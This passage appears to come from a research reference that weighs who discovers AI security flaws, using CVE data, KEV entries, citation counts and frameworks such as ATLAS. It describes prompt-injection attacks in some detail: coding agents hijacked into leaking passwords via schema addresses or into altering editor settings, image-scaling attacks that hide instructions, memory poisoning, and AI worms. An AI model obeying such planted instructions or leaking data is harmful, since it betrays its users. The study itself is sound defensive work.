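Growth since then has been spread across more categories. Between 2024 and 2025, CVEs in LLM tools rose from 419 to 756 and those in agentic AI from 74 to 263. A CVE records the disclosure of a flaw, so these counts cannot support TrendAI's view that the move towards applications is a sign of attackers following AI into everyday use. More products, more bounties or better tools for finding bugs would produce the same increase without any attacks.

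The opening summary of TrendAI's report correctly describes nearly half of the scored flaws as high or critical (1,593 of 3,257). But another 2,829 flaws have no severity score. The share of all 6,086 flaws that are high or critical could therefore be anywhere from 26.2%, if none of the unscored flaws are that severe, to about 73%, if all of them are.

### How many of the flaws involve a language model

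University researchers have read smaller sets of records by hand, which gives a better idea of what the flaws are. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects that developers use to train models, run them and build applications on them. The joint team from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese security company 360 classed 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models. The other 431 were traditional problems such as faulty access controls.

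More than half of those 98 flaws came from careless handling of resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. Some model file formats can contain code, for example, and software that loads an untrusted file may run that code. Another 24 arose because an application used the model's output without checking it. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce a command or database query, which the application would then execute.

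Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied a stricter test, counting a flaw only if the model had to do something for the attack to succeed. Five researchers independently labelled each of the 2,888 flaws gathered from 230 open-source AI components, then settled their disagreements. Only 41 (1.4%) passed. In 20 of these the model wrote code or an expression that the application then ran. In seven it wrote a database query, and in another seven it chose or directed a tool. The rest involved software that displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely.

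Most of the gap between 18.5% and 1.4% comes from differing definitions. A malicious model file attacks the software while the file is loading, before the model produces any output. Wang and colleagues count such attacks as specific to language models, but Ma and colleagues do not. Counting only Wang's 24 cases of misplaced trust in the model's output lowers the share from 18.5% to 4.5%. Ma and colleagues also left out cases with too little evidence, so their figure is probably somewhat low.

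The rare flaws that involve the model tend to be serious. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of their 41 such flaws were rated critical, a much larger share than among ordinary software flaws. That makes sense, because an application that runs whatever its model writes gives a lot of power to anyone who can influence the model.

Shifat and colleagues found more prompt injection in the GitHub advisories. After removing unrelated packages, they labelled a random sample of 100 and found that 18 involved prompt injection, 20 involved agents with too much freedom to act and 44 involved supply chain risks. An advisory could have several labels. They labelled each advisory with the risks that played a part in it, which is a looser test than whether the attack needed the model. They found no new kind of weakness in the code. The advisories had no field recording whether a language model was involved,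 so the researchers had to work this out themselves.

All three studies cover open-source software, so they omit hosted assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where vendors and independent researchers have made many of their best-known discoveries. The CVE list is a fairly good record of conventional flaws in the software around AI models but a poor record of prompt injection.

### Bounty programmes and borrowed credit

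Wang and colleagues also published the sources of their 529 flaws. The largest was huntr, a platform that pays outside researchers for flaws in open-source AI software, which supplied 348, or about two-thirds. The security vendor Protect AI bought huntr in 2023 and relaunched it with this focus. GitHub's database supplied 91 flaws and MITRE's 51. Reports from four vendors supplied the remaining 39: HiddenLayer 24, JFrog 12, Oligo 2 and Protect AI 1. Protect AI's total is therefore either 1 or 349, depending on whether huntr's flaws are counted as its own.

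Wang and colleagues began with 392 Protect AI reports, removed 58 that concerned other software and discarded 326 as duplicates of flaws they had already collected, which left eight. Most of the duplicates were presumably huntr reports under Protect AI's name, since the company owned huntr and publicised what its bug hunters found. If the team had kept Protect AI's copy of each duplicate instead, the company would have looked like one of the most productive finders in the field.

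Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which also pays outside researchers, raises the same difficulty. Girnus and colleagues count 35 AI-related submissions to it, including 15 about Nvidia's products and eight about Tencent's. Eight of the 35 (23%) had a critical rating, compared with 11.1% of all scored AI flaws. TrendAI says this is because researchers who think like attackers find more dangerous bugs. But a programme that pays for flaws can choose the dangerous ones, which would also raise the critical share, and eight critical flaws are too few to show which explanation is right.

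The Initiative also runs Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams attack products for prizes. TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) describes the May 2026 event, where contestants tried to break 10 of the 13 AI targets. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force broke Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to a GPU. The team Out Of Bounds found flaws in Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, and in the database ChromaDB. Teams from Viettel and STARLabs each broke the coding tool Cursor. Contestants in all categories, including browsers and operating systems, won just under $1.3 million in total.

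The people who found these flaws deserve the credit. Palmiotti's discovery belongs to her and IBM, even though an IBM competitor paid the prize. The programme makes a different but valuable contribution by paying for the work, checking that the attack is real and dealing with the maker, sometimes for months. Without the money, some of the hunters would surely have worked on something else. A vendor can fairly say that it paid for and handled such flaws, but listing them in a table as its own discoveries overstates its research and hides the work of independent hunters and rival firms.

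### IDEsaster

In December 2025 the independent researcher Ari Marzouk published "IDEsaster", a set of findings about AI coding tools. He had reported more than 30 flaws in over ten products, and he counted 24 CVE numbers among them.

Most of the attacks follow the same pattern. Text planted in a project or a web page takes control of the coding agent through prompt injection. The agent then does something it is allowed to do, such as editing a file, and an old, harmless feature of the code editor turns that edit into an attack. For instance, many editors automatically download a data file's "schema", which describes what the file should contain, from an address given in the file. A hijacked agent can write a file whose schema address includes a stolen password, and the editor sends the password out when it requests the address. In another version, the agent changes the editor's settings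 so that the editor starts a program the attacker chose.

Marzouk has 24 CVEs, the same number as HiddenLayer has in Wang and colleagues' data. The match is a coincidence, and the two sets cover different products and periods, but Marzouk's total shows that one person can reach a count that would look respectable for a funded company. Neither total counts separate ideas. Marzouk tested one strong idea on many products, and each maker then decided whether his finding deserved a CVE number. Some makers issued none, and Anthropic responded to one of the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning. Marzouk was also one of several people who reported CVE-2025-53773, a GitHub Copilot flaw included in his 24.

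### How often attackers use the flaws

A high CVE count matters less if attackers ignore most of the flaws. To estimate attackers' opportunities, Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 AI services that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular projects, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerable services. Attackers have not necessarily broken into these services.

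Expel, a security company that watches customers' systems for attacks, tried in 2026 to measure whether attackers were using the flaws. It was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 makers of AI tools and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. The figure has serious problems as a statistic, but it is more believable as a broad impression because it is lower than one might expect from a company that sells protection.

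Expel's broad definition of evidence of exploitation includes reports of attacks and entries in KEV, but also published demonstrations, vendors' advisories and scores from EPSS, a system that predicts the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but neither it nor an EPSS score shows that one happened. Of the three flaws Expel lists for Anthropic's Claude tools, one had an EPSS score below 1%, and the only sign of exploitation listed for another is a demonstration on GitHub.

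The arithmetic is also wrong. Expel found evidence for 33 flaws, which is 2.6% of 1,250. The 4.2% figure is close only if the 33 flaws are divided by the 770 CVEs in the ten products that Expel examined in detail, which gives 4.3%. Even the count of 33 seems to result from the post's layout, which lists the "top three" flaws for nine products and the top six for Langflow. Some products may have had more than three flaws with evidence, and others may have had fewer with convincing evidence. The post also gives two different CVE totals for three of the products, including 82 and 55 for LangChain.

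Expel's figures allow a stricter estimate. It classed eleven CVEs in KEV as AI-related, which would be less than 1% of the 1,250. That share is a minimum, because a flaw enters KEV only after somebody has noticed an attack. The true share of AI CVEs that attackers have used is probably above 1%, but nobody has the data to say how far above.

### AI products in the KEV catalogue

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV). A July 2025 copy had 1,381 entries, and Langflow was the only maker of AI development tools listed. CISA has since added more such companies.

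The KEV catalog had at least 14 entries for AI products by 24 November 2026, according to a count made for this reference. The count includes products whose main purpose is to build, train, run or manage AI models or applications based on them. The entries up to August come from Expel's list, the September entry from eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the November entries from 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

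| Product | Purpose | KEV entries, with date added |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI agents from visual blocks | CVE-2025-3248 (5 May 2025); CVE-2026-33017 (25 March 2026); CVE-2025-34291 (21 May 2026); CVE-2026-55255 (7 July 2026); CVE-2026-0770 (21 July 2026); CVE-2026-9198 (5 August 2026) |
| LiteLLM | One gateway to many companies' models | CVE-2026-42208 (8 May 2026); CVE-2026-42271 (8 June 2026); one more (September 2026); CVE-2026-40217 (18 November 2026) |
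| Ray | Spreading AI work over many computers | CVE-2025-62593 (17 August 2026) |
| MLflow | Managing machine-learning projects | CVE-2026-64849 (19 August 2026) |
| GPUStack | Running models on groups of GPUs | CVE-2026-102895 (9 November 2026) |
| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images with AI | CVE-2026-133968 (23 November 2026) |

The rule excludes some borderline products, so a looser rule would give a higher total. Expel includes Trivy, a security scanner into which attackers had inserted malicious code, but Trivy is not an AI product. The September additions also included Kestra, which automates workflows, and Starlette, a general framework for web software. 0dayNews' *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists the makers of the automation tool n8n and the programming notebook Marimo, which people use for AI and many other purposes.

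Thirteen of the 14 entries date from 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 total additions that year up to 27 November, so AI products made up about 4%. That is close to AI's share of all CVEs in TrendAI's 2025 data, but the similarity means little because half of the AI flaws TrendAI counted are in GPU and hardware software, and none of these 14 entries involve such software.

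KEV entries give the product, the weakness and a deadline for repair, but they do not name the finder. Four of the Langflow flaws are credited to different sources. Horizon3.ai, a vendor of automated security testing, found CVE-2025-3248, and the security vendor Obsidian Security found CVE-2025-34291. Aviral Srivastava, who published under his own name, found CVE-2026-33017. The Zero Day Initiative disclosed CVE-2026-0770. Commercial firms found or disclosed three of the four. That sample is too small to rank the groups, but it shows that vendors find flaws that attackers use.

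CVE-2025-3248 let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list* quotes a researcher at the security company Qualys as saying that attackers had used it to take remote control of machines and mine cryptocurrency. In August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were making MLflow servers send requests to internal addresses to steal passwords and keys. The following month, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) described attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which could also be exploited without logging in.

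A KEV entry does help get a flaw fixed. CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to fix the first Langflow flaw it added to KEV (Paganini, 2025, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Makers of vulnerability scanners also respond to KEV entries. Expel found that three large ones covered 94% of the AI-related flaws in KEV, but only 60% of the 33 flaws for which Expel had evidence of exploitation.

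An entry on CISA's list of exploited flaws shows that the flaw was worth fixing, but not that publishing it prevented more harm than it caused. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that attackers tried to use CVE-2026-33017 less than a day after its disclosure. The security company Sysdig recorded the attempts on honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. The speed suggests that the attackers learned of the flaw from the announcement. The disclosure made users safer if they updated within a few hours, but it probably put those who took a week in more danger than before.

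These entries describe weaknesses common in ordinary web software, such as missing login checks, database injection and access to the wrong files, and none is described as prompt injection. Attackers may prefer the older methods because they work every time and a program can try them on thousands of servers. But KEV also misses much of the prompt injection that occurs. It lists flaws by CVE number, so it cannot include an attack on a hosted assistant if the flaw has no number. Prompt injection that steals an email may also leave no trace except an ordinary request for an image, whereas a server mining cryptocurrency soon attracts attention. The absence of prompt injection from KEV is therefore only weak evidence that criminals are not using it.

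### ShadowRay

Attackers can also exploit a flaw for months while the software's vendor denies that it is a flaw. Anyscale's Ray software divides AI work among the machines in a cluster. Its control interface accepted jobs without a password, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the whole cluster. In 2023, researchers from several firms, including Bishop Fox and Protect AI, reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray was meant to run only inside a protected network and that its purpose was to run users' code.

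In March 2024 the security vendor Oligo reported that attackers had been using the disputed flaw since at least September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers could take passwords, cloud keys and data from them, and used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Because the CVE was marked "disputed", many scanning tools did not warn users about the flaw. Anyscale still said the behaviour was intended, but it released a tool to help users check whether their clusters were open to the internet.

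Anyscale had a point, since it did tell users in its documentation to isolate Ray, and people who put a cluster on the open internet had ignored that advice. But so many had done so that the advice was clearly not enough, and the mistake led to complete loss of control. The CVE Program's current rules allow for both views. Under them, a default setting should be treated as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but the assigning organisation may decline to do so if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known.

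Oligo found that criminals were exploiting the missing password check, though it had not discovered the flaw itself. This finding gave users a much stronger reason to act than the CVE record had. Researchers get no CVE number for finding exploitation, and in this case the finding did not lead to a KEV entry either. Ray first appeared in Expel's list of KEV entries in August 2026, for a different flaw.

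## What academic papers cite

A flaw that never gets a CVE number can still influence other researchers, and academic citations are the usual evidence of that influence. Researchers end each paper with a list of the work they rely on or merely mention. Indexes such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar count how often each work appears in these lists.

The indexes handle academic papers well. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) searched both indexes for language-model safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or defences. Each index returned only two papers that the other missed. The indexes handle blog posts and company reports badly, and independent researchers and vendors publish most of their findings in those formats.

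### Why papers collect more citations than blog posts

A published paper usually has a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets an index match citations of it across reference lists. A blog post rarely has one, and people cite it in varying forms. For example, Brodt and colleagues cite an April 2025 post by Rehberger called "Devin AI: Remote code execution via prompt injection". They apparently mean *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, which he published in August after reporting the flaw in April. A program that matches titles and dates would probably miss the connection, though a reader can work it out.

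Rehberger got round the problem by writing a paper himself. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) sorts his attacks by whether they threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three goals that security courses traditionally teach. When he announced the paper on his blog, he said that it summarised many examples from the blog and that he hoped it would help connect traditional security work with academic research on machine learning. It has already given academics a convenient source. Brodt and colleagues cite it for SpAIware, his attack on ChatGPT's memory, although he had described the attack on his blog first.

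Citations also take years to build up. *Security Papers from the 2020s* ranks papers from leading security conferences by their Google Scholar citations and compares each with the average for its year. The percentages imply that, around the start of 2025, the average paper from 2020 had about 67 citations, compared with about 26 for 2022 and about three for 2024. Most of the vendor reports on AI assistants and agents date from 2025 or later, so they would have few citations by now even if academics cited them as readily as papers.

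Individual counts also go out of date quickly. "Do Anything Now", a study of jailbreaks by Xinyue Shen and four co-authors, had 372 citations in January 2025. By July it had 699, according to *Influential Security Papers*, a companion ranking that put it first among all security papers after adjusting for age. Shen's team collected jailbreak prompts that people were already sharing and tested how well they worked. Academics who mention such prompts cite the team's paper because it would be hard to find and credit whoever wrote each one.

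Many citations of this kind only acknowledge a topic. An author who mentions indirect prompt injection in an introduction needs a reference for it, and often picks *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023), which demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat. For jailbreaks, the usual choice is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an automated way to find strings of characters that jailbreak a model. Once a paper becomes the standard reference, authors copy the citation from one another. Someone who reports the same kind of flaw in a new product gets none of those citations, even if the report protects many users.

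Even these two papers are missing from the ranking's ten most-cited papers of 2023, the last of which had 155 citations. The ranking covers only leading security conferences, whereas Greshake's team published at a workshop and Zou's team released a preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for a journal or conference. Readers can learn little about vendors from a ranking that leaves out the standard references on prompt injection and jailbreaks. Citations of Greshake's paper are also slightly harder to count because Brodt and colleagues list it twice, with the authors in a different order each time, so an index might record one citation or two.

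A paper's subject also affects how many citations it can attract. Chu and colleagues gathered 413 papers from the two years after ChatGPT's release, including the 31 benchmarks. Of these, 258 were about jailbreaks, 116 about hallucination (models making things up), and only 39 about prompt injection. Most of the papers came from four hand-picked reading lists, so the proportions are rough, but a paper on jailbreaks clearly has many more potential citers than one on prompt injection. Product makers seem to have the opposite priorities, since the policies that Piao and colleagues examined favoured reports of prompt injection.

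Chu and colleagues also found that benchmarks by prominent authors gathered citations faster, as did those whose code ran without changes, which was true of only 39%. Code quality, as measured by automated checks, had no visible link to citations. These are correlations among 31 papers, and four of the study's six authors also wrote "Do Anything Now", itself a popular paper. If the pattern holds for research on attacks, a vendor's employee whom few academics have heard of starts at a disadvantage regardless of the quality of the work.

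Credit for a famous paper can also shift from one group to another. Zou and his co-authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. The AI security company Gray Swan now says on its website, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that "we published" the paper and that it set off "a gold rush of research". The company may be right about the paper's influence, but this report does not count the paper as vendor research because it did not first appear under Gray Swan's name.

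### Who found the 36 attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain*

Total citation counts favor older work and work that is convenient to cite. A fairer test is to see whose discoveries a recent academic paper about attacks relied on. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt and colleagues, suits this purpose because its table lists 36 attacks and studies, dated from February 2023 to January 2026, with a source for each, whether a paper, a blog post or a newspaper article.

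The count below, made for this reference, assigns each of the 36 to the person or organisation named in that source. Work by university and company researchers together counts as joint. The dates come from the paper's table.

| Finder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Johann Rehberger | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Universities | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
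| Joint teams | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Simon Willison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **All** | **3** | **12** | **21** | **36** |

Three teams produced the four joint entries. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote two of the 2024 studies, which count as joint because Bitton worked at the software company Intuit. Another team attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. The third team is Greshake's. Its paper counts as joint because Greshake and Christoph Endres, two of the six authors, gave the company sequire technology as an affiliation, though Greshake also belonged to Saarland University. Counting that paper as academic would give universities three entries and joint teams three. The "others" are the Guardian, which tested ChatGPT's search tool, and an unnamed person who persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

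Only seven of the 36 sources are papers or preprints: the two from universities, the four from joint teams and Rehberger's *Trust No AI*. The other 29 are blog posts, company advisories, conference talks and news articles. In an index that covered only papers, Rehberger would get credit for one attack instead of 12 and vendors would get none, even though more of Brodt and colleagues' material comes from vendors than from any other group.

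The vendors' 15 attacks come from ten companies. PromptArmor has three, and Aim Security, Noma Security and Trail of Bits have two each. Zenity, Lasso Security, Legit Security, Cato Networks, Radware and Varonis have one each. Rehberger has four times as many as PromptArmor, without a research department. He also publishes more often than most firms and tends to give each product its own post, which raises his count in a table with one row per attack.

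Vendors account for none of the three attacks from 2023 and one of the twelve from 2024, PromptArmor's theft of data from private channels in the workplace chat service Slack, but 14 of the 21 after that. Universities produced two of the twelve in 2024 and shared in two more, but contributed to only one of the later 21, the calendar attack. A likely reason for the shift is that companies began to buy AI assistants and agents in large numbers, which gave security firms products to test and customers who would care about the results. University work from 2025 may also have been awaiting publication when Brodt and colleagues chose their examples.

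The vendors' choice of targets fits the commercial explanation. By the paper's categories, 12 of their 15 attacks are on workplace assistants or coding tools, the AI products that businesses pay for, compared with only three of Rehberger's 12. He more often attacked chatbots with web access or agents that operate a computer. The vendors' attacks include none of the three AI worms, which are planted instructions that make an assistant copy them to other users or systems. One worm came from universities, one from a joint team and one from Rehberger. A worm that spreads between test accounts is alarming, but demonstrating one may be less useful for sales than demonstrating a leak in a product the customer already owns.

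Brodt and colleagues also record how far each attack progressed through their seven stages. The stages start with getting instructions into the model, include surviving into later conversations and spreading to other applications, and end with achieving the attacker's final aim. Ten of the vendors' 15 attacks involved four or more stages, as did eight of Rehberger's 12. Both shares are two-thirds, so by this measure the vendors' attacks were as elaborate as his. Of all 36 attacks, 22 involved four or more stages. The paper's abstract gives this total as "at least twenty-one" and its introduction as "at least fifteen", but its results and the rows of its table support 22.

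The scores deserve some caution because Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote three of the 36 studies. All three reach five stages, the highest score in the table, compared with six of the other 33. Nassi has worked on multistage attacks for years, so he and his colleagues may naturally have designed the framework around features of his own attacks, without intending to favour them.

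### How much the tally depends on the sample

Brodt and colleagues describe their cases as prominent, but prominence depends partly on publicity. A vendor can give an attack a catchy name, such as GeminiJack or ForcedLeak, and pay staff to pitch it to reporters. Brodt and colleagues took their details of Varonis's Reprompt attack from a news site. An equally serious flaw reported quietly would have been less likely to get into the table.

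The selection does not always favour vendors, though. Brodt and colleagues also cite HiddenLayer's work on Google's Gemini for Workspace, a Trail of Bits attack that hides instructions in pictures, and the jailbreak paper by Zou and colleagues, but none of these has its own row. If every attack mentioned in the text had a row, both vendors and universities would score higher.

Removing Nassi's three studies would make the academic share even smaller. Vendors and Rehberger would account for 27 of 33 attacks instead of 27 of 36. Both university papers would remain, but Greshake's would be the only joint paper left.

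Some of the entries are debatable. Willison's entry, on hidden text in images shown to GPT-4V, reports examples that other people had produced, and is credited to him only because Brodt and colleagues cite his post. Two of Rehberger's entries are based on the same conference in December 2025. One of them, an attack on Claude while it controls a computer, closely resembles an entry from October 2024 in which a web page also led Claude to run an attacker's code. If those are the same attack, his total falls to 11. The table also credits him with a GitHub Copilot flaw that several people reported, including Ari Marzouk. A reference list usually names one finder, so it doesn't show this kind of overlap.

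Nine of the vendors' 15 attacks came from firms that specialise in AI security (PromptArmor, Aim, Noma, Zenity and Lasso), and six came from companies with broader businesses. Those six are half as many as Rehberger's, so the vendors' lead depends on young companies that would hardly exist without investors' interest in AI.

The table also covers only attacks that work through prompts. Brodt and colleagues deliberately exclude ordinary software flaws, and their framework has no category for stealing a model through its API or eavesdropping on a chatbot through the length of its words. University researchers and staff at AI developers did much of the best-known work on those two kinds of attack. A similar list of attacks on models themselves would probably include far fewer vendors.

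None of these adjustments changes the main result that academics writing about attacks on real AI products get most of their examples from outside universities. For defences, they mostly cite research papers. Of the first 24 entries in the defences part of the reference list, 22 are research papers, though not all of them come from universities. The other two are an article by the security vendor Sophos and a page from an online guide to writing prompts. An attack on a live product suits a blog post because the finder can show that it worked and publish as soon as the product maker has fixed it. A defence needs to be tested against many attacks and compared with earlier defences, and academic papers are designed to report that kind of work.

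### Academic work on a vendor's discovery

A company's finding can enter the academic literature under other people's names. In June 2025, Aim Security published its research on EchoLeak, an attack that steals data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. In November, Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University published a nine-page case study of the attack in the proceedings of an AI conference series. Their paper has a DOI and an abstract, so it is much easier to cite than a company's web page.

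The two researchers did not discover the flaw. Microsoft had already repaired it, so they presumably worked from published accounts instead of attacking Copilot themselves. They examined why each safeguard had failed and what would have stopped the attack. Their recommendations include keeping trusted and untrusted text apart in the prompt, limiting what an assistant may do with a piece of text based on its source, and controlling more strictly which outside addresses a page may contact. Unlike Aim, they had no product to sell, and they published these remedies where students and other researchers would look.

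The paper's title calls EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, which is close to Aim's claim. Repeating a company's claim in a conference paper makes it look better established, but the case study was not an independent search for earlier attacks. Future authors may well cite Reddy and Gujral for EchoLeak and so credit the university with a vendor's discovery. Brodt and colleagues cited Aim's advisory instead, although the academic paper was already out.

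Ideas from universities reach practitioners by similar routes. Greshake and his co-authors presented their work at the 2023 Black Hat conference, which draws security professionals. Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called the accompanying paper the "most thorough review of prompt injection attacks" he had seen up to then. Citation indexes don't record endorsements like that, which can bring a paper to thousands of programmers who never read conference proceedings.

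### Image-scaling attacks

Trail of Bits showed that image-scaling attacks, described in academic papers from 2019 and 2020, threatened products in everyday use. These attacks exploit the way software shrinks a picture. Image-recognition systems of that period often required pictures of a fixed size, so software shrank each one before passing it to the model. An attacker could prepare a picture that changed into a different image when shrunk, so the model received something a person looking at the full-size picture would not see.

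The trick works because shrinking an image discards most of it. The simplest way to reduce an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 is to keep one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the entire small image while leaving more than 90% of the large one untouched. More sophisticated methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on the pixels with the most weight.

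Shrinking can be written as a function *S* that turns a large image *x* into a small one. The attacker chooses the small image *t* that the model should receive, then looks for the smallest change *d* that makes *S*(*x* + *d*) nearly equal to *t*. The smaller *d* is, the less likely a person is to notice the change in the full-size picture. The attacker has to know or guess which shrinking method the product uses, since a picture made for one method may not work with another.

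In 2019 such an attack might have made a model mistake one object for another. A modern assistant can read text in pictures and may treat it as an instruction. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures whose hidden text appears only after the product has shrunk them. The company's researchers, Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain, used one to steal a user's data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers. The attack also worked on other Google products, including Google Assistant and the web version of Gemini, and on the AI service Genspark. This is a form of indirect prompt injection that even a careful user could miss, because the picture looks normal at full size. Showing users the reduced version that the model receives would reveal the text.

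SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that the technique was not new. Academics had worked out how to control the shrunken image a model receives years before assistants could act on instructions hidden in a picture. Trail of Bits recognised that the old method had become more dangerous and tested it on products people use.

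## How findings enter security frameworks

Companies use security frameworks as checklists when they plan tests, write policies or choose products, so a finding listed in one can reach people who never saw the original blog post or paper. Each framework's editors set their own standard of evidence, and these standards differ widely.

### What an ATLAS entry contains

MITRE's ATLAS records both individual attacks on AI systems and general types of attack. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* traces it to a 2020 project that MITRE ran with Microsoft and relaunched under its present name in 2021. MITRE took the layout from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Tactics are the attacker's goals, such as exfiltration, and techniques are ways of reaching them. A case study describes one attack and lists the technique used at each step.

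One of the oldest case studies in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested whether malware could hide its web traffic from a machine-learning detector. They read an academic paper about a similar detector, gathered about 60 million traffic headers and trained their own detector as a stand-in. They then removed header fields that malware seldom needs and kept adjusting the headers until the detector classified them as harmless. *ATLAS* assigns each of the six steps its own technique, such as "Create Proxy AI Model" for training the stand-in.

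Anyone can propose a case study for MITRE ATLAS. MITRE (2022) introduced an online form that produces a file for the submitter to email, and the ATLAS team reviews it and replies with comments. The attack has to exploit a vulnerability that compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The website also checks each uploaded file automatically, but a copy of MITRE's documentation at Ecosyste.ms describes only a check of the file's format, so the team has to judge the evidence. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that people can now propose techniques and mitigations through a similar process, and that MITRE publishes a new release every month.

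A finding can enter a security framework even if the product maker does not consider it a flaw. The security vendor Lumia showed that an attacker with access to a computer could take login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop applications and use them to read conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Microsoft said the attack crossed no boundary that would justify a CVE number. MITRE still published it as a case study in ATLAS. ATLAS also includes an attack in which Rehberger planted false memories in ChatGPT, a finding OpenAI had at first dismissed. Frameworks can therefore keep a permanent public record of findings that are missing from other counts.

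### OWASP, NIST and CWE

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes ranked lists of ten risks. Volunteers propose candidates, discuss them and vote. They need not show that anyone has attacked a particular product, so a place on a list mainly reflects agreement among practitioners. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications has ranked prompt injection first since the list began in 2023, and OWASP added a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025. Steve Wilson founded the LLM project while he was an executive at the security vendor Contrast Security, but the 2025 edition's references for prompt injection lean towards academic and independent work. They include two posts from Rehberger's blog, Greshake's paper on indirect prompt injection and the jailbreak paper by Zou and colleagues.

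University researchers shape *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), far more than they shape ATLAS. It surveys published research and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. Most of its references are academic papers. NIST released a draft for public comment in 2023. Two of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition came from Robust Intelligence, a security vendor that Cisco had bought, and the others came from NIST, Northeastern University and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

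The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), another MITRE catalogue, lists kinds of software weakness. CVE records cite CWE numbers to explain what went wrong in a product. CWE-1427 covers software that builds a prompt from outside input without properly separating that input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of Praetorian, a security vendor, submitted it in June 2024. A working group on AI commented on the draft, and MITRE published the entry that November. Greshake's team had demonstrated indirect prompt injection more than a year before Rattray's submission, so he was writing up a known weakness in a form that others could use to label CVE records.

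### Who supplied the ATLAS case studies

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. The table, compiled for this reference, sorts them by who MITRE says reported the attack or, if it names no reporter, who MITRE says carried it out. The years show when MITRE created the entries. The second row includes research staff at AI developers, regardless of whose product they examined.

| Source | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Total | Labelled as incidents |
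|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | 6 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 | 36 | 9 |
| Product makers and AI developers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Independent researchers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Universities | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Joint teams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **All** | **13** | **3** | **6** | **23** | **23** | **68** | **18** |

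No entry has a creation date in 2021 or 2024. The dates are slightly unreliable, since an entry about the December 2022 attack on the machine-learning framework PyTorch is dated ten months before it happened.

Vendors supplied just over half of the case studies overall, and 28 of the 46 added since the start of 2025. The 36 attacks listed by Brodt and colleagues show the same shift towards vendors. The vendors' early entries mostly concerned flaws in security products, such as a malware detector from Cylance that accepted malicious files if they contained a certain string of text. Their recent entries are mostly about assistants and coding agents.

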